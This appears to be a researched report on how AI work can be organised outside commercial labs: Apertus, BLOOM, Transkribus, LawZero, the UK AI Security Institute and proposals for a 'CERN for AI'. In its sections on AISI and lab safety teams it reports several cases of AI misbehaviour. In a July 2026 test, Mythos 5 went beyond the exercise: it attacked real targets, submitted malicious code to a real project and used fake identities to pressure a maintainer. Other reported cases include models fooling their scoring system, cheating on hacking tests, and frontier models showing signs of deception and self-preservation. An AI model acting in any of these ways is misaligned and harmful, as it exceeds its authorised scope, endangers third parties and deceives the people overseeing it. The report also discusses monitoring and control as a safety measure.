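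In November Google also agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). The fund wants applied projects of this kind. A charity that depends on Google and Nvidia is not wholly outside the market either, though nothing suggests that these donors have influenced what Ai2 publishes.

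### The gap in money and capability

The Swiss universities did not rent their chips, so the price of Apertus is hard to state. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the main training run would have cost $12 million to $18 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs.

| Money | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run of Apertus 70B, at assumed rental prices | $12–18 million | 2025 |
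| Ai2's project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation | $152 million | Reported March 2026 |
| Everything held by Ai2's main backer | $3.1 billion | Reported March 2026 |
| Anthropic's public share offering | $81.3 billion | November 2026 |
| Computing that Anthropic had committed to buy | About $800 billion | Before its November 2026 listing |

These sums are of different kinds, but the gaps between them are far too large for that to matter. Anthropic's offering raised 26 times the assets of Ai2's main backer, a foundation that also has other causes to support. Switzerland could spend more, but Apertus already uses a significant share of the country's public research computing, and the project's community lead admits that this is controversial.

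Federico Magnolfi, who works for a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The gap looks slightly longer on the English knowledge test in the table above. Apertus 70B scored 69.6%, almost the same as the 70% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which had appeared nearly three years earlier. The two models were not tested under identical conditions, and a single test is a crude measure. Version 1.5 does better on nearly every test, but the best models have also improved, so two to three years seems a reasonable guess for the gap in late 2026 as well.

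Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus team, says the aim is to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on. The team does not claim to be competing. Providing this is a sensible use of public money, but it means Apertus does not replace or slow down any frontier lab.

### Who decides, and what they give up

The people who build Apertus also test it and judge whether it is ready, and Ai2 decides for itself what to release. No outside body seems able to stop either from releasing a model, as the foundation's safety committee can at OpenAI. Neither appears to have withheld a model on safety grounds, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because neither has yet had a model as dangerous as Claude Mythos. For the same reason, nobody knows how they would behave if they had one.

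Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, cut off an abusive user or be sure that anyone installs a correction. To keep some contact with users, the Apertus team requires anyone who downloads version 1.5 to accept a usage policy and give an email address, which it can use to send updates. It also promises new weights at least twice a year, partly to deal with requests to delete personal data. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* strongly advises users to replace their copies every six months. Careful users like the canton of Ticino will probably do so, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it.

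Anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing requests, so the safest time to remove dangerous knowledge is before training, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue. However, their toxicity filter screens for bigotry, violence and abuse, so it might not catch a scientific paper that explains how to make a virus spread more easily.

### Do models behind the frontier add any risk?

The usual defence of releasing these models is that better ones are already free to download. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a stronger model from Alibaba or Meta, so Apertus adds almost nothing to the danger. This argument is convincing for the releases so far.

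Language may be an exception. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that a model trained on so many languages could produce propaganda in languages that other models handle badly. Propagandists working in those languages might have no better alternative.

The reply also depends on what companies do. If fully open models stayed two years behind the frontier, one of them would match Claude Mythos Preview in about April 2028. By then a company would probably have published the weights of a model at least as capable, and software makers would have had two years to fix their products. But if companies stopped publishing weights, because of new laws or to protect their sales, a public model could become the best one available to criminals. Its developers would then have to decide for themselves whether to release a model that capable, a decision others now make for them.

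### If public money paid for a frontier model

A government could close much of the gap by spending billions instead of millions. It would then face the choice that Anthropic faced with Claude Mythos. Anthropic restricted access and kept the weights private, and a public laboratory could do the same only by giving up part of the openness that now distinguishes it from a company. It could still publish its safety tests and let outside researchers examine the weights and training data on the laboratory's own computers.

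The reason for building the model would matter as well. Schlag has said that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* mentions the US export controls that took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. Publishing the weights protects very well against being cut off, since no government can take back a copy that others already have. This also makes publication a poor way to handle a model that might turn out to be dangerous.

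Apertus 2.0 is in training on thousands of chips and is due in early 2027. The team is concentrating on programming, mathematics and the ability to carry out long tasks independently. The programming and long-task abilities also make a model good at attacking software. Apertus 2.0 will probably still be too weak to cause much concern, so this is a good time for the universities to say which test results would lead them to withhold a model's weights, and who outside the project would check.

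## BLOOM and Transkribus: AI built by volunteers and by a cooperative

Paid staff at established institutions built Apertus and OLMo. BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, came from a looser group of mostly unpaid researchers who called their project BigScience and tried to make decisions by consensus. Transkribus, a service that reads handwritten documents, belongs to READ-COOP, a cooperative whose members include archives and universities that use the service. Only READ-COOP is legally a cooperative, but both projects gave a say to people whom a company or ministry would normally leave out.

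### How BigScience organised its volunteers

The project began in January 2021 with a request for time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics chips. Companies were training large language models privately, and the organisers wanted outside researchers to be able to study one of about the same size. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had come out two years before it.

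More than 1,200 people registered for the project, according to its technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022), but far fewer did the work. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) could trace contributions by only 365 people to anything the project released. They helped run the project, and several worked for Hugging Face, the company that hosted it, so this is an insiders' account, though a fairly frank one.

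Participants divided themselves into working groups on data, model design, engineering, evaluation, law and ethics. The number of groups grew from 10 to 30, and anyone could propose a new one. Most working documents were open to everyone in the project. Before moving on from a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who had relevant expertise or was directly affected.

An ethical charter set out the values that all the groups shared, such as inclusivity and openness. People could rank these values differently but could not dismiss any of them. Few participants engaged with the charter until they had a first draft to argue about. The organisers asked for their views on the final version in a questionnaire, which reached busy people but left less room for discussion.

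The groups working on data had a harder time. The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so they had to do much of their work at the same time, with mixed success. Ideally they would have agreed on how to govern the data before looking for sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and then revised the rules in light of what they found. They chose the languages deliberately instead of taking whatever the web supplied, but they had no money to license text that its owners wanted to sell.

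BigScience had no investors but still had to hurry, as the Apertus team did later. Hugging Face often provided staff and other resources when a deadline was near and the volunteers had not settled something. Two of its employees also managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help. Most of the suggestions in a survey at the end, which only 24 people answered, were for more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier.

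### A licence that forbids some uses

According to yjernite, in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, many participants discussed how to release BLOOM. They wanted to be open but worried about misuse. They decided to publish the weights under a new Responsible AI License (RAIL), which grants broad rights to use the model but forbids specific uses.

BigScience drafted a licence for BLOOM that also covers models derived from it. The project explains in an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that it ruled out uses for which the model was technically unsuited, or which raised ethical or legal concerns. One clause of the licence forbids publishing text generated by the model without stating clearly that a machine wrote it.

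These terms would have been hard to enforce, because BigScience could not watch what people did with the published weights. Anyone who discovered a breach would have had to identify the user and probably go to court. BigScience was not a legal entity and had no money for anything except computing, so it could not have hired a lawyer itself. The licence probably influenced companies whose lawyers read licences but made little difference to anyone planning a fraud.

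It could also hinder honest work. One researcher complained that the clause about machine-written text would affect the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking prose. Labelling the text as machine-written would make it less convincing as ordinary prose.

Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that the Open Source Initiative's influential definition of open-source AI requires that people may use a system for any purpose without asking permission. BLOOM does not meet this requirement. Smith and colleagues also ask who gets to decide what counts as responsible use. For BLOOM, the participants who had the time and interest to take part decided. They came from a wider range of countries and professions than a typical company's legal department, but nobody had elected them to represent the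 public.

The licence has outlasted the community. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* adapted the terms for any kind of AI model. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adopted a version, and BigCode, one of BigScience's successors, kept use restrictions in its own licence.

BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop in May 2022, before BLOOM was released. Some of its groups continued as separate projects, but BigScience had no employees of its own to correct faults or answer complaints afterwards. That was tolerable for a research model in 2022, but a model as good at attacking software as Claude Mythos would need someone to remain responsible for it after release.

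### Who owns Transkribus

Users of Transkribus upload images of old letters, court records or parish registers, and the service turns them into text. Users can correct the text and use their corrections to train a model on a particular style of handwriting. On average, the service gets about 5% of handwritten characters wrong.

Between 2013 and 2019, €10.6 million in European Union grants paid for the research behind Transkribus and its first working service. The universities involved then needed other funding, so they founded READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. Nearly all of them are members of the cooperative, several have sat on its board, and one of the article's two referees did not approve it. The figures below are probably reliable, but the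 article's praise for the cooperative calls for more caution.

The rules on votes come from READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022).

| Type of member | Minimum purchase | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual user | 1 share (€250) | 1 |
| University, archive, company or other organisation that uses the service | 4 shares (€1,000) | 1, rising to 5 with 20 shares (€5,000) |
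| Investing member, who supports the aims but is not eligible to use the service | As above | 1, rising to 5 with more than 1,000 shares (over €250,000) |

Investing members together can hold at most a quarter of the votes. This isn't strictly one member, one vote, but nobody can buy control. A library gets five votes for €5,000, while an investor would have to pay €250,000 for the same number. Members elect the board and can dismiss it, and any group with a tenth of the votes can call a special meeting.

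READ-COOP's shares earn no interest. Part of any surplus goes into a reserve, and the board may propose refunds to members, for instance in proportion to how much they use the service. Whatever is left has to stay in the cooperative. In *A cooperative to unlock our written past*, READ-COOP promises to reinvest every profit. Members who leave can reclaim what they paid for their shares, less any losses, but have no claim on the reserves. However, members could dissolve READ-COOP with three-quarters of the votes cast at a meeting, and then share out what remained. OpenAI's foundation, as a charity, could not share out its assets in this way.

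### What pays for the work

READ-COOP now has more than 250 members in over 35 countries, but they contribute little of its money. In October 2024 it had 227 members, 45% of them individuals. Individuals paid €62.50 a year and institutions paid €250, so annual fees would have come to less than €40,000. Individuals held a tenth of the shares. If most of them had one share each, all the shares together were worth about €250,000, a fortieth of what the European Union had spent on the technology.

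Most of the income therefore has to come from customers, whether or not they are members, who buy credits to process pages, take out subscriptions, or hire READ-COOP to transcribe whole collections. In 2024 READ-COOP had the equivalent of 20.75 full-time employees, and staff costs were about 70% of turnover. If we assume that each full-time equivalent cost between €60,000 and €80,000 a year, turnover was roughly €1.8 million to €2.4 million.

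READ-COOP grew quickly, from 3 employees at the end of 2020 to 35 at the end of 2023. Staff costs reached 85% of turnover, and in early 2024 it had to cut its workforce slightly. So a cooperative can overexpand even with no outside investors demanding growth. It can then correct the mistake without worrying about a share price, but it still has to cover its costs.

### What members decide

Members vote each year on the accounts, any surplus, and the general principles of business policy. The statutes do not list credit prices among the matters for a vote. Managers consult members on prices, and Terras and colleagues describe discussions before changes such as the one in January 2024, when 100 free credits a month replaced a single allowance of 500. Members also get discounts, which gives them a reason to prefer that other customers pay more.

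They have more influence over data, because READ-COOP needs theirs. Its newer models depended on members' corrected transcriptions, which it used with their consent and credited to them. Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive, for example, contributed to a model for Dutch handwriting. An archive that disliked how READ-COOP used its documents could refuse to supply more, which may give it more influence than its five votes do.

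Member ownership hasn't made Transkribus very open. Users can export their own documents and transcriptions, but the core software and recognition models are secret. Terras and colleagues explain this much as a company would, saying that publishing the underlying model could lead to misuse and threaten the business. They also acknowledge that the closed software helps to keep users from leaving.

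Attendance at the annual meeting has fallen as the membership has grown. In 2020, 62% of members attended or sent a proxy, and in 2025, 29% did. That is still high for a cooperative, since earlier research found that 95% or more of members often take no part. But changing the statutes requires half of all voting rights to be present, and the 2024 and 2025 meetings fell short of that. To change the statutes in either year, the board would have had to call a second meeting, which has no minimum attendance.

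### Do users make careful owners?

The main safety argument for a cooperative is that its owners suffer from its mistakes. The archives would, because they would have to correct or publish bad transcriptions. But they can compare a transcription with the original page, so they could probably get decent quality from an ordinary company. Ownership helps them more with things they can't check when they sign up, such as whether the supplier will double its prices or sell their data once they depend on it.

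Most of the people who suffer from a mistake by Transkribus have no vote in READ-COOP. In October 2024 Transkribus had 235,000 registered accounts, about a thousand for every member of the cooperative, although one university may represent many users. Mistakes could also harm people who don't use Transkribus at all. READ-COOP has won a grant from the Gates Foundation to transcribe Nigerian healthcare records, and a patient could be harmed if the system misread a dose or a diagnosis. A cooperative, like a company, leaves regulators and the courts to deal with this problem.

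Terras and colleagues cite research, including Hansmann's, that found cooperatives do best when their members want similar things. Archives and historians mostly want similar things. The users of a general-purpose model include hospitals, advertisers, students and armies, and they are unlikely to agree on which requests it should refuse.

Slow decisions are a less serious problem than they first appear. READ-COOP's managers run it from day to day, and members meet only occasionally. Consensus caused delays at BigScience, but it also gave a participant with a serious worry a real chance of holding something up. That could help with an irreversible decision such as releasing model weights, but it would be dangerous in an emergency, when someone has to shut a system down before everyone has been heard.

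Capital is the harder problem. Under READ-COOP's statutes, a contract worth more than €50,000 has to go to the board, whereas frontier labs spend billions on computing. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that develops and hosts its own AI for others to use. READ-COOP doesn't plan to build large language models. Its directors told Park (*Bringing AI back to the community*, 2026) that it would connect existing ones to Transkribus instead. Users will have to opt in, and READ-COOP will tell them what data the outside model receives and for how long. Members can vote on that arrangement but not on how the commercial lab trains or tests its model.

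They may come to rely more on such models. For its September conference, Transkribus (2026) scheduled a session on how to position itself as general-purpose models enter a field that used to favour specialised ones.

### Sharing computing power

A cooperative of companies or governments could raise far more money than one made up of archives. The nearest precedent in READ-COOP's history is discouraging. In 2012 and 2013 its later chair, Günter Mühlberger, discussed a cooperative through which universities would buy text recognition in bulk at a lower price, but it was never set up. OpenFold is a better example, because competing drug companies help to pay for its protein models. Those companies can share a tool and still compete on drugs, but AI labs would have to share the computing power they compete for.

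Votes would also be difficult to allocate. READ-COOP can limit each member to five votes because none has invested very much. A company or country that paid for half the chips would be unlikely to accept the same number of votes as one that paid for a hundredth. If votes were instead allocated by investment, the cooperative would look much like an ordinary company.

If members did agree, the cooperative could make safety tests a condition of using its chips, as NIH did with its grants in 1976. This would work only for members with no better source of computing, and the leading labs buy their own. Smaller labs would be the most likely to join. If each used its share to build a separate AI model, the cooperative would add competitors to the race, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors make a disaster more likely. The cooperative would reduce the number of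 competitors only if its members gave up their own projects and built one AI model together, as some people want an alliance of states to do.

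## LawZero and the UK AI Security Institute: public money for safety research

Governments can also pay for safety research at organisations that have no AI product to sell. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, is designing an AI system to monitor other AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. Neither loses customers when it finds a problem. But LawZero needs more money for its plans than its first donors gave it, and AISI can test companies' newest models only if the companies agree.

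### Why LawZero became a nonprofit

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded LawZero in June 2025. According to BetaKit, LawZero said that frontier models were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation, and that it chose nonprofit status to be "insulated from market and government pressures".

Commercial and government pressures could both distort this kind of research. Companies mostly want to build agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because customers will pay to have work done. A government may want the most powerful system it can get, for its armed forces or to keep up with a rival, as the American atomic programme showed.

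LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would explain and predict things without goals of its own. It would give the probability that an answer is correct, rather than a definite answer. It could therefore estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, so that somebody could block the action in time.

LawZero started with about US$30 million. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, according to TRT World. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that a grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million by August. That was enough for a small team to develop the method. But Bengio said at the launch that the monitor must be at least as intelligent as the agents it monitors, and that donors, governments or AI labs would have to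 pay to train it on the same scale. LawZero turned to governments for funding, whereas OpenAI had gone to investors when donations fell short.

### The money from Canada and Germany

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. This is about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025, assuming 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. But Anthropic raised nearly 400 times as much from its public share offering, so LawZero will need a much cheaper method or more backers to match the models it wants to monitor.

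The two governments also have industrial aims. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure AI is built "on Canadian terms". In February the two countries had launched an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and share the economic benefits. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation.

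Having an office in Berlin and using chips in Canada probably doesn't compromise LawZero's research. Local chips may even make it more independent, because the big American cloud companies it might otherwise rent from have invested in the labs whose models it hopes to monitor.

The aim of sovereignty could cause more trouble if the research succeeds. A good monitor would do most for safety if every developer used it, including American and Chinese ones, but a minister who has paid for a national advantage may want domestic companies to have it first. Scientist AI could also have many uses besides monitoring, such as drug discovery (LawZero, 2025). And anyone could turn a very good predictor into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. If a government that was a major funder wanted to use Scientist AI in that way,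 LawZero would have to go against its wishes to withhold the system.

LawZero therefore can't claim to be as insulated from governments as it was in 2025. The words "up to" suggest that it may not receive the full amount, which gives officials some influence even if they never use it. Having two government funders helps a little, because neither can set LawZero's direction alone. Nothing suggests that either has interfered, but they announced the funding less than three months ago. A funder can change a nonprofit without controlling its board, as at Ai2. A grant agreement that guaranteed LawZero's right to publish its results and share its methods abroad would protect it better than its legal form does.

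### A tester without legal powers

AISI grew out of a task force that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. It is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model, delay a launch or correct a fault.

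The government once promised to give AISI a basis in law (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI does not seem to want such powers either, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

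Ministers can easily change what AISI does because it has no legislation of its own. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Its work changed less than the new name suggests, and it has continued to study how chatbots flatter and persuade people. But a minister could end that research without a vote in Parliament.

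Parliament has had trouble questioning AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

AISI publishes a great deal, including free testing software and its results for named models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it also withholds some information. At one point it had published only two detailed evaluations, along with anonymous results for 22 models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Testers had got past the safeguards of all 22. It makes sense to withhold the methods, since criminals could use them, but withholding the models' names mainly protects the companies. AISI has since named more models, and not only when the results were flattering. Although AISI depends on OpenAI's goodwill, its *Updates on AISI's work* includes a finding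 from September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs the agents also acted against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 acted against real targets in nine of its 43 runs. An OpenAI model did so in one of its 35 runs.

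AISI had given the agents access to the internet and switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. But it had not limited what they could reach online, although it did so in all its other evaluations. It had no monitor that could stop a run in progress, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that going beyond the exercise appeared to be the only way to succeed. AISI admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

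AISI had warnings on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action. That day it published a study that found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. AISI could have paused briefly to check its own arrangements.

AISI had no sales to lose, yet it still traded containment for realism. Commercial labs had made similar mistakes, so a habit shared across the field explains this one better than the profit motive does. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, responded to AISI's report with "It happened again." On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic found these cases only because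 OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the fourth day of the unauthorised activity and stopped every run within an hour, whereas OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible for its own incident. AISI therefore seems to have been no more careful than the companies beforehand, but quicker to respond.

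### What each side disclosed, and what changed

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure or decision |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AISI discovers the activity and stops the runs |
| 4 August | AISI publishes a summary and a technical report, and Anthropic issues a short statement |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its new precautions and gives a first view of the causes |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it has tightened its controls and can resume most tests |
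| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate studies of the model's behaviour |

AISI took a week to tell the public, which is fast for an organisation reporting its own mistake. By then it had searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Its summary names the two models that went out of bounds but not the other five.

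To their credit, AISI and Anthropic both accepted some of the blame, even though AISI would have looked better if the model was at fault, and Anthropic if the test was. AISI said its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security but also acknowledges that the company's models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when researchers in Anthropic's October study replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

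In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. AISI and Anthropic also each planned a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that monitors now watch tests as they run. Anthropic had resumed its own internal hacking tests by the end of August. AISI had no product waiting for launch, which may be why it could pause for longer. But the pause also had a downside for safety, because AISI examined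 GPT-6 Astra before its release during those two months, presumably without the riskiest tests.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow certain rules. For example, the tests must normally run without internet access, and testers must state clearly what the model may do. The rules are sensible, and AISI has adopted similar ones. Still, a company is setting conditions for the public body that checks its models, and a less scrupulous company could use such conditions to make the tests easier to pass.

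### Access that others can take away

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for selected partners without letting AISI test it first. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The evidence points to the US government as the reason, rather than to retaliation for AISI's embarrassing report on Mythos 5, published four weeks earlier. Anthropic said that only American organisations had the model, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials test new models before AISI did.

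AISI kept some access throughout, and by October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that this would continue but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. So AISI depends on British ministers, the companies and a foreign government. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it could not override an American export ban like the one in June.

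Commercial secrecy also limits what the public can learn even when a company cooperates. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed confidential details from the published report. A committee of British MPs asked about the missing passages. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, refused to supply them because they could help other developers, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify.

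### Outside researchers and a lab's own safety team

AISI can run the same tests on rival companies' models, and it also looks for weaknesses in the systems that several labs use to monitor their own AI. Competitors would rarely let one another do this, although OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in their 2025 pilot. As part of a government, AISI can draw on classified information about weapons and hostile hackers. It can also publish bad test results without losing sales, because it doesn't sell models. LawZero's advantage is that it can spend years on a type of AI that no customer has asked for.

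AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which Canada had joined in July 2025, chose 60 projects, with total funding of £27 million from AISI and its partners. Its advisers include Bengio and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee (Government of Canada, 2025). The Alignment Project needs expert advisers, but the field is so small that the same experts advise public funders and oversee companies. It also offers researchers venture capital from private investors, so even this public scheme is partly commercial.

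A lab's own safety team can see and change how a model is made. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool the system that scored it. In April the company paused changes to its training exercises for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the exercises. After the summer's incidents, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty exercises, and it became much more likely to do harm in simulations. AISI could try a similar experiment on an open-weight model, but it cannot correct Claude's training. LawZero can train its own system as it likes, though what it learns may not apply to the companies' models.

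A lab's team works for managers who also have to think about revenue and can overrule it in private. If AISI finds a danger, it can tell ministers or the public, but under present law the company still decides whether to release the model. A legal right to test models before release would end AISI's dependence on the companies' consent, and a power to delay a release would let it act on what it found. Neither would give Britain a frontier model of its own to study, which is one reason some researchers want an international safety laboratory.

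## CERN and the proposals for a CERN for AI

Scientists and politicians who want an international AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments fund CERN, which publishes its results and has lasted for more than 70 years. The proposals for a CERN for AI differ widely. Some would create a European competitor to OpenAI, while one would gradually merge the leading developers into a single project.

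### What the treaty requires

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954, when many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States and no European country could afford to compete alone. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* puts the time from the first speech to a ratified treaty at about four and a half years.

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens attribute much of CERN's success to this treaty. Only governments fund the laboratory, so companies have no vote. Each member state sends a scientist and a political delegate to the governing council, and no single country controls it. Its funding is secure enough for projects that take decades.

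The treaty also bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. John Ellis, a physicist who has long worked with CERN, writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that the laboratory takes both rules seriously. If an institute does some military research, CERN works with it only if a fence separates the civilian groups from the others. Ellis thinks the ban on military work helped CERN become a world centre, with about 12,000 visiting researchers from more than 100 countries.

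CERN can be this open partly because armies and companies have little immediate use for its discoveries, whereas they have many uses for AI.

### Could the collider destroy the Earth?

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started in September 2008, smashes protons together at very high energies. Some people feared it would make tiny black holes that might swallow the Earth, or strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself. Physics World reported that two men, one of them a trained nuclear physicist, had sued in Hawaii to stop it.

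Two groups reviewed the danger. The first, made up of independent scientists according to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, reported in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. The second, Ellis and four colleagues, reached the same conclusion in 2008. Physics World lists all five as CERN scientists, but CERN said people from a Californian university and the Russian Academy of Sciences also helped prepare the report.

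Both groups argued that nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth and the stars. A cosmic ray needs far more energy than a proton in the collider to produce an equally violent collision, because it hits a target that is standing still. For the collider's design energy of 14 TeV (a unit of energy used in particle physics), and a proton whose mass is equivalent to 0.00094 TeV, the cosmic ray needs about

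14² ÷ (2 × 0.00094) ≈ 100,000 TeV.

Astronomers have detected cosmic rays about a thousand times more energetic than that. Such rays have struck the Earth and the Sun for billions of years without destroying either.

This simple version has a gap. Whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, so a small black hole might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay. The 2008 review therefore also relied on very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, which would stop even a fast black hole. These stars have survived, so any black holes they trapped must grow too slowly to matter. For strangelets, the review used measurements from an American collider.

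CERN can be criticised for judging the safety of its own project. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the president of CERN's council asked for a second opinion. The committee's 20 members came from outside CERN, and five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, studied the review closely before the whole committee endorsed it. But the members were physicists who advised CERN, and most physicists in the field wanted the collider to run. Nobody was assigned to make the best case for stopping, a role Ord suggested for the bomb's ignition check. The judge in Hawaii dismissed the lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction, without assessing the physics.

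The conflict of interest probably did little harm because, unlike the secret ignition check, CERN's argument was public and anybody with the training could look for mistakes. CERN's reviewers could also cite the survival of old stars as evidence, so readers did not have to trust their judgement. There is no similar natural evidence about superhuman AI, so an AI laboratory would need reviewers who were more independent than CERN's.

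### Three versions of a European laboratory

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

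The laboratory would run many ambitious research programmes at once, each for five to seven years, and would accept that most might fail. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as finding out how models reach their answers or building models whose outputs provably stay within set limits. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that the money would otherwise go to work that produces quick results. This fear is reasonable even for a laboratory without investors, because they also expect it to make Europe more competitive from its first day.

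The proposed laboratory would have two security tiers. Programmes in the lower tier would mostly work openly with universities and companies. The upper tier would contain research that could help attackers, and vetted staff would do nearly all of it in-house. At first the laboratory would publish its models' weights. When models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them.

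Representatives of the member states would approve major release decisions, with votes partly weighted by how much each country had paid. Companies could advise but not vote. One board of independent experts would advise the representatives on release. Another would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish part of its findings.

This arrangement keeps investors out of the decision but gives governments a commercial interest. Petropoulos and colleagues think that selling access to the best models could bring in more than the programmes cost, and that members could share the benefits. Delays for safety would then cost the decision-makers money, as they would cost OpenAI's foundation.

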